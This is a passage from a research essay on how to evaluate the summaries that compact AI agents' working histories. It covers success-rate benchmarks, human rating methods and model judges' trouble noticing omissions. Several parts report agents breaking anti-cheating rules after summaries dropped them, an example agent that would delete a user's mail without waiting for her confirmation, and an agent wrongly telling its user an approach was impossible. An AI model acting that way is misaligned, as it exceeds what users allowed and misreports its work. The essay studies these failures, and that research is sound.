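The limit is stricter than it looks. Suppose the agent did resume with its full history. The number of actions it needs varies from run to run, and the original run's remainder is one draw from that distribution. The resumed run is another draw. Each is equally likely to be the longer one, so if ties never happened, the resumed run would go over the limit half the time:

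P(resumed run needs more than T − b actions) = 1/2.

Ties make this probability smaller, and they are probably common when only a few actions remain. The argument also assumes that the researchers picked the original run at random from the successful ones and that the agent doesn't speed up when it has fewer actions. Under these assumptions, even a perfect summary could score between about 50% and 100%.

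This is a real concern because running out of actions caused 91.6% of the failures in research, 92.0% in coding and 97.7% in office work. Some of those runs might have succeeded with a few more actions. Run lengths vary a lot in research, where successful runs used a median of 55% of the actions allowed.

*CompAct-Bench* argues that the action limit does not explain the failures, because among research tasks with the same cut, those with more actions left were not significantly more likely to succeed. This doesn't settle the matter, because each limit comes from that task's own run, and 40 actions can be as tight for a long task as 4 are for a short one. Better evidence comes from a task where the agent had 140 actions left. It submitted a wrong answer when starting from eleven of the twelve summaries, mostly after 29 to 70 actions, so the limit was clearly not the problem. The 86.1% at the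 late coding cut also shows that the limit often leaves enough actions to finish.

The comparisons under equal limits are still sound. Some compactors are better than others, and a summary adds about 26 points on research tasks. It is still unknown how much worse an agent performs with compaction than without it.

### Summaries against simply hiding old output

An earlier experiment did include an agent with its full history. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) ran three versions of the open-source coding agent SWE-agent on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The first kept everything. The second summarized 21 turns at a time and kept the latest ten word for word. The third used *observation masking*, which replaced every tool output more than ten turns old with a line such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity" and kept all of the agent's reasoning and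 commands.

| Agent's model | Full history | Masking | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

Each figure has a margin of error of three to four points. In four of the five rows, shortening the history did no measurable harm, and in most of them it cut the cost of a run by about half. Lindenbauer and colleagues write that neither method significantly reduced the share of bugs solved, but both drops in the last row are significant by their own test, and nine points is a large loss. The models are also from 2025.

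Masking shows why one might prefer to test the outcome. Tool outputs make up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, so a judge checking a masked history for missing information would find a lot missing. Yet the agent solved about as many bugs with a masked history as with a carefully written summary. This comparison would have been hard to make with a rubric for summaries, because a masked history isn't a summary.

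Summaries also made the agent work for longer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash (not thinking), the average run took 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking, and with Qwen3-Coder the difference was 13%. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to give up. If summaries also lengthen other agents' runs, the result of a success test depends on how much time the agent has. Here the agent had up to 250 turns, so it could take a detour and still finish, but under the limit in *CompAct-Bench* the same detour could count as a failure.

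The result may not hold for tasks with shorter tool outputs, and masking needs some tuning. In the coding agent OpenHands, the ten-turn window performed much worse, and masking matched summaries only with a window of 58 turns.

### Flat scores and lost rules

Both experiments kept the original task prompt word for word, so neither could have shown the loss of a rule stated in it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, from October 2026, did not preserve the prompt this way. It accepts that task success is worth measuring but finds that the usual tasks measure it in a way that hides the effects of compaction.

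The researchers used one coding agent, OpenCode, in which the summary replaces the whole history, including the user's first message. They gave it three kinds of long task: reproducing a machine-learning paper (PaperBench), rebuilding a command-line program from its documentation and an executable copy (ProgramBench), and training a small language model (PostTrainBench). They varied the threshold at which compaction begins from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Between the lowest and highest thresholds, the number of compactions per run fell from about 15 to about 2 for GPT-5.4 and from about 5 to about 0.7 for Claude Opus 4.6.

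The scores of these two models barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, did worse on PaperBench when it compacted often. It scored 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at settings of 260,000 tokens or more. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compacted too rarely for its results to be informative.

"Flat" needs some qualification. The researchers ran only a few tasks from each benchmark, twice per setting, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support any conclusion. The scores also exclude runs that produced no valid submission. PaperBench had no such runs, but they were common on the other two benchmarks, and a test of whether agents can finish should count them. The paper reports these failure rates by compaction method, and no method was consistently worse, but it doesn't report them by threshold.

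Meanwhile, the summaries omitted more of the agents' instructions as runs went on. ProgramBench has three rules against cheating, which forbid copying the original program, forbid using the internet, and require an original implementation. The first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, despite an explicit instruction in the compaction prompt to include constraints that should persist. The average also varied by model, from 0.51 rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

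These differences make the upward trend harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 compacts less often than the GPT models, so it probably contributes little to the averages for late compactions. Part of the rise from one missing rule to two may therefore occur because the models still compacting are those that lose more rules. This doesn't affect the loss measured at the first summary.

To see whether the same happens with real users, the researchers took 44 recorded coding sessions from the SWE-chat dataset and had a model extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. The summaries lost 6.2% of feature requirements, such as adding a particular button, 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. A second model judge found more losses overall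 (24.5%), but it also found that feature requirements were lost less often than the other two types. Maya's "delete nothing until I confirm" is the kind of instruction that the summaries lost most often.

According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, scores stay flat while rules are lost because the agent's files on disk show its progress, but none of them contains the rule against using the internet.

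This explains why the scores hold up, but not why summaries omit rules. Summaries keep feature requirements, which the agent could recover from the code, and drop process instructions, which it couldn't. The researchers' other suggestion fits better. They propose that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a rule. The two mechanisms together are worse than either alone, because the summary loses information that the files can't replace, and the score doesn't reflect the loss.

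The obvious fix is to count a run as successful only if the agent also followed the rules. When the researchers scored every rule-breaking run as zero, the average fell from 0.03 below the task's mean in runs with no compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more. The raw score stayed within 0.07 of the mean regardless of the number of compactions. However, runs with many compactions are also longer, which gives an agent more time to break a rule, and most of the violations by Claude Opus 4.6 came before any compaction. Agents broke rules about twice as often when the latest summary omitted them as when it still contained them, but there were only 26 such violations, so the difference could be chance.

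Scoring rules in this way makes the approach less attractive, because someone again has to write an answer key that lists the rules and defines what counts as breaking them. The test for Maya's inbox would have to include "no deletions before she confirmed", and its writer would have to know that she had set that rule.

The studies' different limits help explain why scores stayed flat in one and fell steeply in *CompAct-Bench*. The first gave agents six to ten hours and let them reread their files, while *CompAct-Bench* allowed no more actions than a successful run had needed. A loss that sets an agent back ten minutes does not show in the first study's scores, but it can make the agent fail in *CompAct-Bench*.

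### Which loss caused the failure?

To find out why runs failed, *CompAct-Bench* again used a model judge. GPT-5.6-Sol first read each history, without seeing any summary, and listed what the agent would need to continue, about 28 items per task. It then checked each summary against the list and labeled six kinds of error. In a separate pass, without seeing the summary or the labels, it read what the agent did next.

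The table covers failed runs only. The last column gives the behavior that became more common when the error was present, in percentage points.

| Error in the summary | Share of early failures | Share of runs that ran out of actions | Behavior that accompanies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An important fact is missing | 47.8% | 48.8% | Repeating finished work (+18.2) |
| A statement contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% | Repeating finished work (+7.4), acting on unverified claims (+7.3) |
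| An open hypothesis appears as settled | 56.7% | 46.0% | Acting on unverified claims (+5.2) |
| A settled question is missing or open again | 0.0% | 3.6% | Repeating finished work (+14.2) |
| Completed or pending work is wrong or missing | 55.2% | 44.6% | Repeating finished work (+13.8) |
| A goal or restriction has changed or is missing | 25.4% | 24.3% | Acting on unverified claims (+10.5) |

The pattern makes sense because an agent repeats work when it doesn't know what it has already done, and acts too soon when its goal is distorted or it is falsely certain. In one research task, the history contained a school that matched two clues and conflicted with two others. One compactor put the school under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted the wrong answer after two actions.

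The evidence that these errors cause failures is weaker than the table makes it look. At least one of the six errors appears in 92.5% of early failures and 85.8% of other failures, but there are no figures for successful runs, whose summaries may contain nearly as many errors. The percentages for early failures are also consistent with a total of only 67 runs, so the ten-point differences between the two columns could be due to chance. Most summaries also have several flaws at once. Across all summaries, the judge found 25.3% of items missing and 5.6% distorted, or about seven omissions and one or two distortions per summary.

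Even a close reading of a single run can point to the wrong cause. In another research task, the agent had to find the name of a yacht that a seabird had attacked. The name, *Seeker 1*, had already appeared in the search results, on a page that looked like spam. Nine of the twelve summaries omitted the name and the other three dismissed it. With three actions left, the agent failed from every summary, and *CompAct-Bench* attributes this to the omission. But in the original run, the agent had the full history and didn't use the name either. It guessed that a birdwatching magazine had carried the story, and opened the right issue on its second-to-last action. In at least two of the runs after compaction, the agent noticed the same magazine and then ran out of actions, so an agent with the full history might have done no better.

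A developer could answer such a question by restoring one missing item at a time and rerunning the agent. With seven omissions and three runs for each, explaining one failure would take 21 more runs.

### Checking the summary against the next steps

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, found a way to learn what an agent needs that takes less extra work. Normally the agent waits while the compactor writes the summary. In their system, it keeps working from the full history in the meantime, completing an average of 2.1 more steps in web research and 3.7 in coding. A model judge then compares the new summary with these steps, which show what the agent does when nothing has been removed from its context.

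The judge gives the summary two scores from 0 to 10, one for whether it supports the agent's current plan and one for whether it contains the facts that the plan's steps rely on. If the average is at least 7, the agent switches to the summary and keeps its latest steps word for word. Otherwise, the system uses the judge's explanation to repair the summary. In one coding task, for example, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone, but the summary told it to remove the function everywhere. An agent still working from the full history would leave the second file alone and start testing, so the mismatch between its actions and the summary would be visible before any damage.

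This replaces the difficult question of whether anything is missing with a check against a fixed reference, the agent's own next steps. It also provides a few steps of the uncompacted control that *CompAct-Bench* lacks.

Chen and colleagues tested the system with two fairly small open models on BrowseComp and SWE-bench Verified, at three compaction thresholds each. Success rose in all twelve combinations, by 2.6 to 8.8 points in coding and 1.3 to 4.6 in research. The research percentages fit a sample of 150 questions, so those gains amount to two to seven questions each and are credible because they are consistent. Runs also finished 11% to 40% faster because the agent no longer had to wait. When the researchers kept the parallel work but accepted every summary unchecked, success stayed close to the ordinary level, so the check accounts for the improvement. A judge with only 3 billion parameters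 did nearly as well as the agent's own model, and slightly better at one threshold.

The largest gain, from 22.0% to 30.8%, is surprisingly big given that the judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of summaries in coding. The threshold in that test was about a fifth of an average run's length, which suggests around five compactions per run. At a rejection rate of 7%, about 30% of runs would then include at least one repair (1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.30), and repairs would have to turn nearly a third of those runs from failures into successes. That is possible, but it would mean that the judge was very good at finding the summaries that would have caused failures.

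The method can only detect errors that show up within a few steps. Chen and colleagues report that 97% of compaction errors in research tasks first showed in the agent's next step, and 88% of those in coding tasks showed within three. But neither benchmark is about standing instructions. If compaction happens while Maya's agent is still sorting newsletters, its next steps may not involve deleting anything, and a summary that omits her instruction would pass.

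### Cost and noise

Running agents to the end is expensive, and the results are imprecise unless there are many runs. In the masking experiment, one pass over 500 bugs with Qwen3-Coder and summaries cost about $320 (500 × $0.64), and the result had a margin of error of about four percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500. On PostTrainBench, a single run can occupy a high-end processor for ten hours, which helps explain why there were so few runs.

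*CompAct-Bench* saves some money by starting from the cut, but it still requires 7,200 resumed runs: 200 tasks, twelve compactors and three runs each. The 95% confidence interval is 62.0% to 74.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 59.0% to 72.0% for second-placed Gemini 3.8 Flash. The benchmark can separate the best compactors from the worst but not the top few from each other. A test of this size is unlikely to show the effect of changing two sentences in a compaction prompt.

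The published scores are described as averages over three runs per summary, yet for eleven of the twelve compactors, every score corresponds to a whole number of tasks, such as 137 out of 200 for Claude Opus 5. Averaging three runs would normally produce fractions of a task, in thirds, unless all three runs agreed nearly every time. The scores seem more likely to reflect one verdict per task, in which case they contain more random variation than three-run averages would.

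The summaries themselves vary too. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, had four open models summarize the same history ten times with the same prompt. For histories of 4,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the summaries' length was 20% to 34% of the mean, depending on the model. For 96,000 tokens, it was 43% to 172%. Summaries of the longer histories also differed more in content. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between summaries of the same text was 0.65 to 0.83 for the shorter histories and 0.47 to 0.62 for the longer ones. Stronger models than these may vary less.

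*CompAct-Bench* generated each summary only once. Across 200 tasks, lucky and unlucky summaries partly cancel out, and the confidence intervals reflect some of this variation. On a single task, though, we can't tell whether the compactor is weak or just happened to produce a bad summary, even with repeated runs from that summary.

Finally, a success rate depends on the agent that reads the summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote summaries for three larger models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about as well on PaperBench with Haiku's summaries as with its own. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell by more than half, to 0.18, and GPT-5.4's fell by about a quarter, to 0.43. A compactor that passes the test with one agent may fail it with another, so a developer who switches models has to rerun the test.

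## The case for human raters as the standard

Someone has to decide what counts as finishing a task before anyone can measure whether an agent has finished it. Only Maya can say that an inbox emptied without her permission is a failure. People who treat human raters as the standard start from cases like hers. They think a fact matters because of what somebody wants to do with it. While the agent sorts newsletters, it doesn't matter that the landlord dispute may be over, but losing that fact is a problem if the landlord's lawyer writes to Maya tomorrow.

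A programmer's wishes may also change as she works with an agent. *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that she keeps giving the agent feedback, so a summary has to contain both what the agent needs now and whatever her next remark might make relevant. An agent that works through a benchmark task alone gets no such feedback, so its success rate can't measure how well the summary prepared it to respond to feedback.

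The other half of the argument is that human judgment gives a model judge's score its meaning. If GPT-5.2 gives an answer 4 out of 5 for completeness, the score is right only if it matches the judgment of someone entitled to make it, such as the user or an experienced colleague. In practice, supporters of other methods mostly accept this. Factory defended its judge by citing agreement with people, and *G-Eval* defends its method by reporting correlations with human ratings. Chen and colleagues prefer to check a summary against the agent's next steps, but they object to ordinary summary metrics partly because these treat all facts as equally important and correlate poorly with human judgments of importance. If every other method has to be checked against human judgment, then people are already the standard, and the open question is which people to ask and how.

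### How people rate summaries

On a *Likert scale*, a rater grades a named quality, usually from 1 to 5. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) used four qualities: coherence (the sentences form a well-organized whole), consistency (the source supports every statement), fluency (each sentence is well written) and relevance (the summary selects the important content). Its definition of relevance told raters to penalize repetition and excess but didn't mention missing content. A summary that omits the instruction "delete nothing until I confirm" could therefore get four good grades. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) words the relevance criterion more strictly, as whether the summary contains "all and only the important aspects".

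In a *pairwise preference* test, the rater sees two summaries and picks the better one, as Zheng and colleagues' labelers did with chatbot answers. This is easier than scoring each summary because raters don't have to agree on what a 3 means. But the result is only relative, so a summary can win even if both compactors dropped Maya's instruction.

The *Pyramid method*, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, replaces the grade with a count. People who summarize the same text choose different facts, and as Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown observe in *The Pyramid Method*, summaries with different content can be equally good. So several people each write a summary, and annotators break these into content units, which are single facts regardless of wording. The weight of a unit is the number of human summaries that contain it. The score of a new summary is then

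score = (total weight of the units it contains) / (highest total possible with the same number of units).

Suppose four people read the history of Maya's session and each write a handover note:

| Content unit | Weight | In the agent's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 messages by Friday | 4 | Yes |
| Delete nothing until Maya confirms | 4 | No |
| The accountant's messages must stay | 3 | Yes |
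| 312 newsletters are candidates for deletion | 3 | Yes |
| January to June is done | 2 | Yes |
| The path of the candidate list | 2 | No |
| Travel bookings have their own folder | 1 | Yes |
| The landlord dispute may be over, and Maya will check | 1 | No |

The agent's summary makes seven statements. Five match a unit. The other two ("A candidate list exists" and "The landlord dispute is over") match none and get a weight of zero. The best possible summary with seven units would contain the seven heaviest, so the score is

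(4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1) / (4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1) = 13 / 19 ≈ 0.68.

Suppose only one of the four note writers had mentioned the instruction. Its weight drops to 1, the best possible total drops to 16, and the same summary scores 13/16, or 0.81. The weights measure how many people thought of a fact, which is a decent guide to importance in a news story but a poor one for a rule whose loss can lead an agent to empty an inbox. The method also penalizes the false statement about the landlord no more than a harmless irrelevant one. Still, it makes people's priorities explicit, and once the units are written, anyone can use them to score multiple compactors on the same history.

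### SummEval's two panels

SummEval shows how much ratings depend on the rater. Fabbri and colleagues collected summaries of 100 news articles from 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each of the 1,600 summaries on the four qualities. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarization, and the third had written a senior thesis on it. The crowdworkers were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, had each completed at least 10,000 approved tasks, and earned an average of $12 an hour. Raters saw each article with five summaries in random order, one of which was the human-written reference.

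At first, the experts agreed slightly less than the crowdworkers did. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.41 for the experts and 0.49 for the crowdworkers. The experts then rechecked the scores they disagreed on most, this time seeing each other's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise comes from corrected mistakes, but people who can see each other's scores also tend to converge, so 0.41 is the better estimate of how well the experts agreed independently.

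The correlation between the experts' and crowdworkers' ratings was close to zero. One article described a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist filmed him. A garbled summary made it sound as though the tourist had fallen and the cover had filmed it. The experts gave this summary 2.0 for consistency and an accurate summary of the same article 5.0, while the crowdworkers gave them 3.4 and 3.8.

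Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, worked out what this means for model judges. One judge, the open model Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, scored all 1,600 summaries, and Narayanan compared its scores with each panel separately. The table gives the correlations:

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
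|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A developer would rate this judge moderately good after validating it against the experts, but would reject it after validating it against the crowd. The experts predict the crowd's scores no better than the judge does, so the gap isn't due to a flaw in the judge. Using a larger judge doesn't close the gap either. Across six versions of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with a dip in between, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053.

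The crowdworkers' scores predicted one another well, so they were not guessing. Their scores varied with the article but not detectably with the system that wrote the summary. The system accounted for about 1% of the variation in their scores, which is what chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. A panel like this might report that inbox sessions get better summaries than debugging sessions, but it would be useless for choosing a compactor because it would rate them all about the same.

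This is the difference between reliability and validity. *Reliability* is how consistently raters score the same thing, and *validity* is whether the scores measure what the researcher wants to know. For coherence, the reliability of the average score was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd, so the crowd was slightly more reliable. Researchers often correct a judge's correlation for noise in the human scores by dividing it by the square root of those scores' reliability. For the crowd's coherence scores, this gives 0.030 / √0.83 ≈ 0.033. The correction changes almost nothing, and the crowd's high reliability makes the comparison look sound even though it is useless.

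The reason the panels differ is unknown. The crowdworkers rated once and never saw each other's scores, while the experts had a second round. But that round was for scores that were far apart, so it seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. The result would look much the same if the crowd's scores had been attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles. The crowdworkers would still agree with one another and their scores would still vary by article, but the scores would show no other pattern. Nothing shows that this happened, but Narayanan's main statistical check on the crowd's scores, recomputing how well the raters agreed with one another, would not reveal it. Narayanan concludes only that the panels are not interchangeable, and warns against reading the result as evidence that crowdworkers do poor work.

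A more serious problem for the human-rater view is that the experts agreed best on consistency and much less on relevance. One expert's scores correlated 0.93 with the average of the other two on consistency, but 0.60 on relevance, where the judge's correlation with the expert panel was practically the same. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) reports a similar weakness for conversations. The average human annotator identified 41.4% of the utterances that counted as important, while a small model trained on other annotators' labels identified 56.3%. So people agree least about what is important, the question on which they are supposed to be the authority, and a model can already do about as well as one of them. A defender could reply that SummEval's experts, unlike Maya, had no purpose of their own in reading the articles and had to imagine what a reader might want.

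### One label for a whole summary

Many benchmarks ask raters for a single yes or no on whether a summary is faithful to its source. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence is enough for a no. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human labels follow this rule. They had five open models judge each summary sentence separately in four benchmarks, then combined the verdicts by taking either the minimum, which applies the strict rule, or the mean, which gives partial credit. If one of a summary's three sentences is unsupported, the verdicts are 1, 1 and 0, so the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67.

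The human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. For the largest model on HaluEval, the correlations were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. Model errors could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm is enough to pull the minimum down to 0. An annotator therefore labeled 492 sentences by hand, and all five models' error rates were low enough to rule this out. Zhang and colleagues also reviewed summaries that were labeled "faithful" even though all five models had flagged the same sentence. Of 78 such sentences, 61 were unfaithful.

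HaluEval is weak evidence about human raters, though, because its labels for summaries come from how the examples were made. The summaries labeled faithful are the news sites' own highlights, and ChatGPT wrote the ones labeled unfaithful. The other benchmark with a uniform result does not have this problem, but its gaps are within the margins of error for most of the models.

The term "averaging bias" may also misdescribe what raters do. Suppose a rater applies the strict rule but notices each error independently with probability p. A summary with k errors then passes with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.5, half of the summaries with one error pass, as do an eighth of those with three. The pass rate falls as the number of errors rises, much as it would if the rater were averaging, but the cause is that the rater overlooks some errors.

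A "faithful" label on a long summary doesn't mean that every statement in it is true. The label also covers only what the summary contains, so it can't show whether an instruction was lost. Stricter raters wouldn't solve this for compaction. The judge in *CompAct-Bench* found about seven omissions and one or two distortions per summary, so nearly every compacted context would fail and the label would no longer separate good ones from bad. Asking people about individual items avoids both problems.

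### Where people see errors

Asking for more detail works only if raters can find the errors. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) tested this with short highlights that a model had written from hotel descriptions for the travel site trivago. In the study, 124 paid crowdworkers marked the exact words that were wrong and labeled each error as incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. Two people marked each of 496 highlights, and GPT-4o and Gemma 3 did the same task.

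The table shows agreement as an F1 score, which is 1 if two raters mark exactly the same passages and 0 if they have none in common. The score doesn't take the type of error into account.

| Raters compared | Longer descriptions | Shorter descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o and a person | 0.19 to 0.26 | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 and a person | 0.16 | 0.20 to 0.23 |

When the error type also had to match, agreement between two people fell to 0.20 and 0.11. Schmidtová and colleagues write that none of the models reaches the human baseline, which is true for the longer descriptions. But on the shorter ones, GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

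However, the baseline is very low. As attention checks, every worker received two highlights with glaring errors, such as a Hudson River view from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed, whereas Gemma 3 passed its check. The researchers seem to have kept everyone's work, since 124 people rating eight highlights each would give 992 ratings, exactly two for each of the 496 highlights. When the company's own experts looked at 60 of the marked passages, they found no real error in 32. These figures therefore measure how an unfiltered crowd performs, and careful people might agree much better.

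The mistakes were worse for longer hotel descriptions, and even those are much shorter than the history of an agent's work. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a statement as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the source, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. After spending almost £800, they concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and subjective judgments.

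### Who could rate an agent's summary

Reading a single agent run takes a while. Reviewers of industrial agents needed 8 to 12 minutes per run in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026). Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) needed about 20 minutes per run on one benchmark and 30 on another that involved code, even though a model judge had already flagged possible errors for them.

A history that triggers compaction is likely to be longer than these. At 0.75 words per token and 250 words per minute, 100,000 tokens take five hours to read. If three experts each read 100 such histories once, to match SummEval's 100 articles, they would spend 1,500 hours in total before scoring anything. Much of the text is also tool output, which few people would read carefully for even five minutes.

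Estimates based on news summaries understate the cost of human rating. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* put it at 10 to 20 times that of ChatGPT, which cost $3.20 for SummEval's 1,600 summaries. At $12 an hour, 20 times that amount pays for only 12 seconds per summary, so the true ratio must have been much higher, even for news.

No study seems to have asked a panel of people to rate whole compacted contexts from agents. The existing human checks are narrower. Wang and colleagues had one person read 50 compacted contexts and judge, without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts, whether each still contained a named constraint. The person and the model agreed on all 50. This check is quick because the person needs only the summary and the constraint, not the history. *CompAct-Bench* reviewed some of its judge's labels against the histories, but does not report how many were reviewed or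 the rate of agreement.

*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian et al., 2026) comes closest to having humans rate what compression loses. The study covered memory systems, which rewrite past conversations as stored entries that an agent can look up later. Annotators traced sampled facts to these entries and graded the loss. In a system called MemoryOS, 98.4% of the facts survived without loss. In Memory-R2, 72.6% did, while 14.8% had partial loss, 6.0% had major loss, and 6.6% had no entry. Yet the two systems' accuracy on LongMemEval, a test with questions about past conversations, differed by at most 1.2 points with each of three models. *Memory Tax* also found that stored facts can be hard to retrieve, which may explain why MemoryOS's better retention didn't help. A compacted context differs because the agent can see all of it, but the result shows that even careful human ratings of retention may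 not predict performance.

For some tasks, a model can replace ordinary annotators but not the person who sets the standard. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an expert auditor answered three yes-or-no questions about the notes on 522 support cases: whether they covered the customer's issue, whether they recorded what the support agent had promised, and whether they accurately reflected the conversation. GPT-4o matched the auditor better than a majority vote of human annotators did on almost every measure, and was about 15 times faster. Judging the accuracy of either one still required the auditor's answers.

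Maya is the closest thing to an auditor for her own inbox. She knows she told the agent to wait without having to read 100,000 tokens, and the complaints that Woolford and Suzuki collected show that users do notice when an agent stops following standing instructions. But she is an authority only on what she asked for, not on what the agent found out while she was away. In Woolford and Suzuki's case study, the agent wrongly called an approach impossible. Its user was another model playing a person who doesn't review the work closely, but a human in that position might well have believed the claim.

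Asking users how satisfied they are is not enough. Sumida and colleagues had 40 people chat with an AI diary companion for four months under seven memory settings. Depending on the setting, the companion could answer between 19.7% and 70.1% of test questions about past conversations, but users' satisfaction hardly differed. Memory clearly came up in only about 3.5% of sessions. When a user referred to something from an earlier session, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation higher if the companion's reply showed that it remembered. This comes from only 48 sessions, and the correlation is barely significant, but it suggests asking users about specific things at the moment they matter. After compaction, for example, the program could show Maya the standing instructions in the summary and ask whether any are missing.

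## Can a model judge notice what a summary leaves out?

A judge can find a distortion by comparing a sentence in the summary with the history. If the summary omits Maya's instruction, there is no sentence to compare, and the rest of the text reads normally. In an open check for omissions, the judge therefore has to work out what should be there. Developers already rely on such checks. Gemini CLI prompts the model to check whether its summary lost anything critical. Under Li and colleagues' rubric, the judge looks for missing constraints and failures. Factory's completeness criterion is easier to apply because the probe question defines what the answer should cover. If judges are bad at noticing omissions, a good score on an open check is weak evidence that nothing important is missing.

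### Deleted lines and inserted lines

The simplest test is to give a model a text and a copy with some lines deleted, and ask which lines are missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, did this with 14 models, using poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. They deleted about a tenth of the lines, and the two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens. For comparison, they gave three of the models copies with extra lines about Harry Potter and asked for those instead. The table gives F1 scores, here out of 100:

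| Lines to find | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted from poems | 73.5 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Inserted into poems | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Deleted from code changes | 35.7 | 31.3 | 29.0 |
| Inserted into code changes | 97.1 | 92.1 | 86.2 |

The average difference is 57 points, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem and the prompt told the models to expect such lines. Lines from another poem would have been a better control. The scores for deleted lines are still poor for a task that a simple program could do perfectly.

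Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights each piece of its input using a "key" computed from that piece. A deleted line has no key, so it can't receive any weight. When the researchers put the words "missing line" at each gap, the three models' average scores rose by 16 to 22 points. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where to look, which would help a human reader too. An evaluator can't use these markers to find omissions, because placing them requires knowing where the gaps are.

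These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Even if they do, a judge of summaries has to look for missing meaning as well as missing lines, because a summary rewords almost everything. Fu and colleagues warn that a perfect score on their test would not show that a model can handle omissions in general.

### Clinical notes with a known gap

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) describes a harder test, which uses notes of medical consultations. AI scribes now write many such notes from recordings, and in three audits that the paper cites, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. The researchers did the study at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and they designed one of the methods they recommend, so they have an interest in the result. They have released the benchmark, the prompts and most of the judgments.

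The test required notes that definitely lacked a particular fact. Clinicians' notes from two public datasets of consultations were a possible answer key, but a model that compared 98 of them with their transcripts found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one dataset and 7.1 in the other. Over half the discrepancies in the first dataset were missing facts. Other notes expressed too much certainty. For example, one doctor had said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded it as a diagnosis. Discrepancies were this common partly because the model judged strictly and one dataset's notes were deliberately brief. Still, an evaluator who used these notes as the answer key would miss any fact that both the scribe and the clinician left out.

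Fox and colleagues therefore built their key from the transcripts:

1. A model extracts a *fact sheet* from the transcript without seeing any note. Each required item is a single fact with a supporting quote.
2. Three model critics check that the transcript supports each item, that the item matters, and that nothing comes from outside the transcript. A model gets one chance to fix the sheet, and the researchers drop it if material problems remain.
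3. A model repairs the clinician's note to match the fact sheet. The result is the clean note.
4. Software removes one fact from the clean note, or adds or alters one, and other models verify the change.

The researchers tested the extraction on consultations they had written themselves, with lists of the facts. The sheets that passed the critics contained 646 of the 650 listed facts. Real recordings were harder. In one dataset, the first version of the prompt left material errors in a third of the sheets, partly because it turned garbled audio into confident statements. After several corrections, the researchers had to drop only 7% of the sheets.

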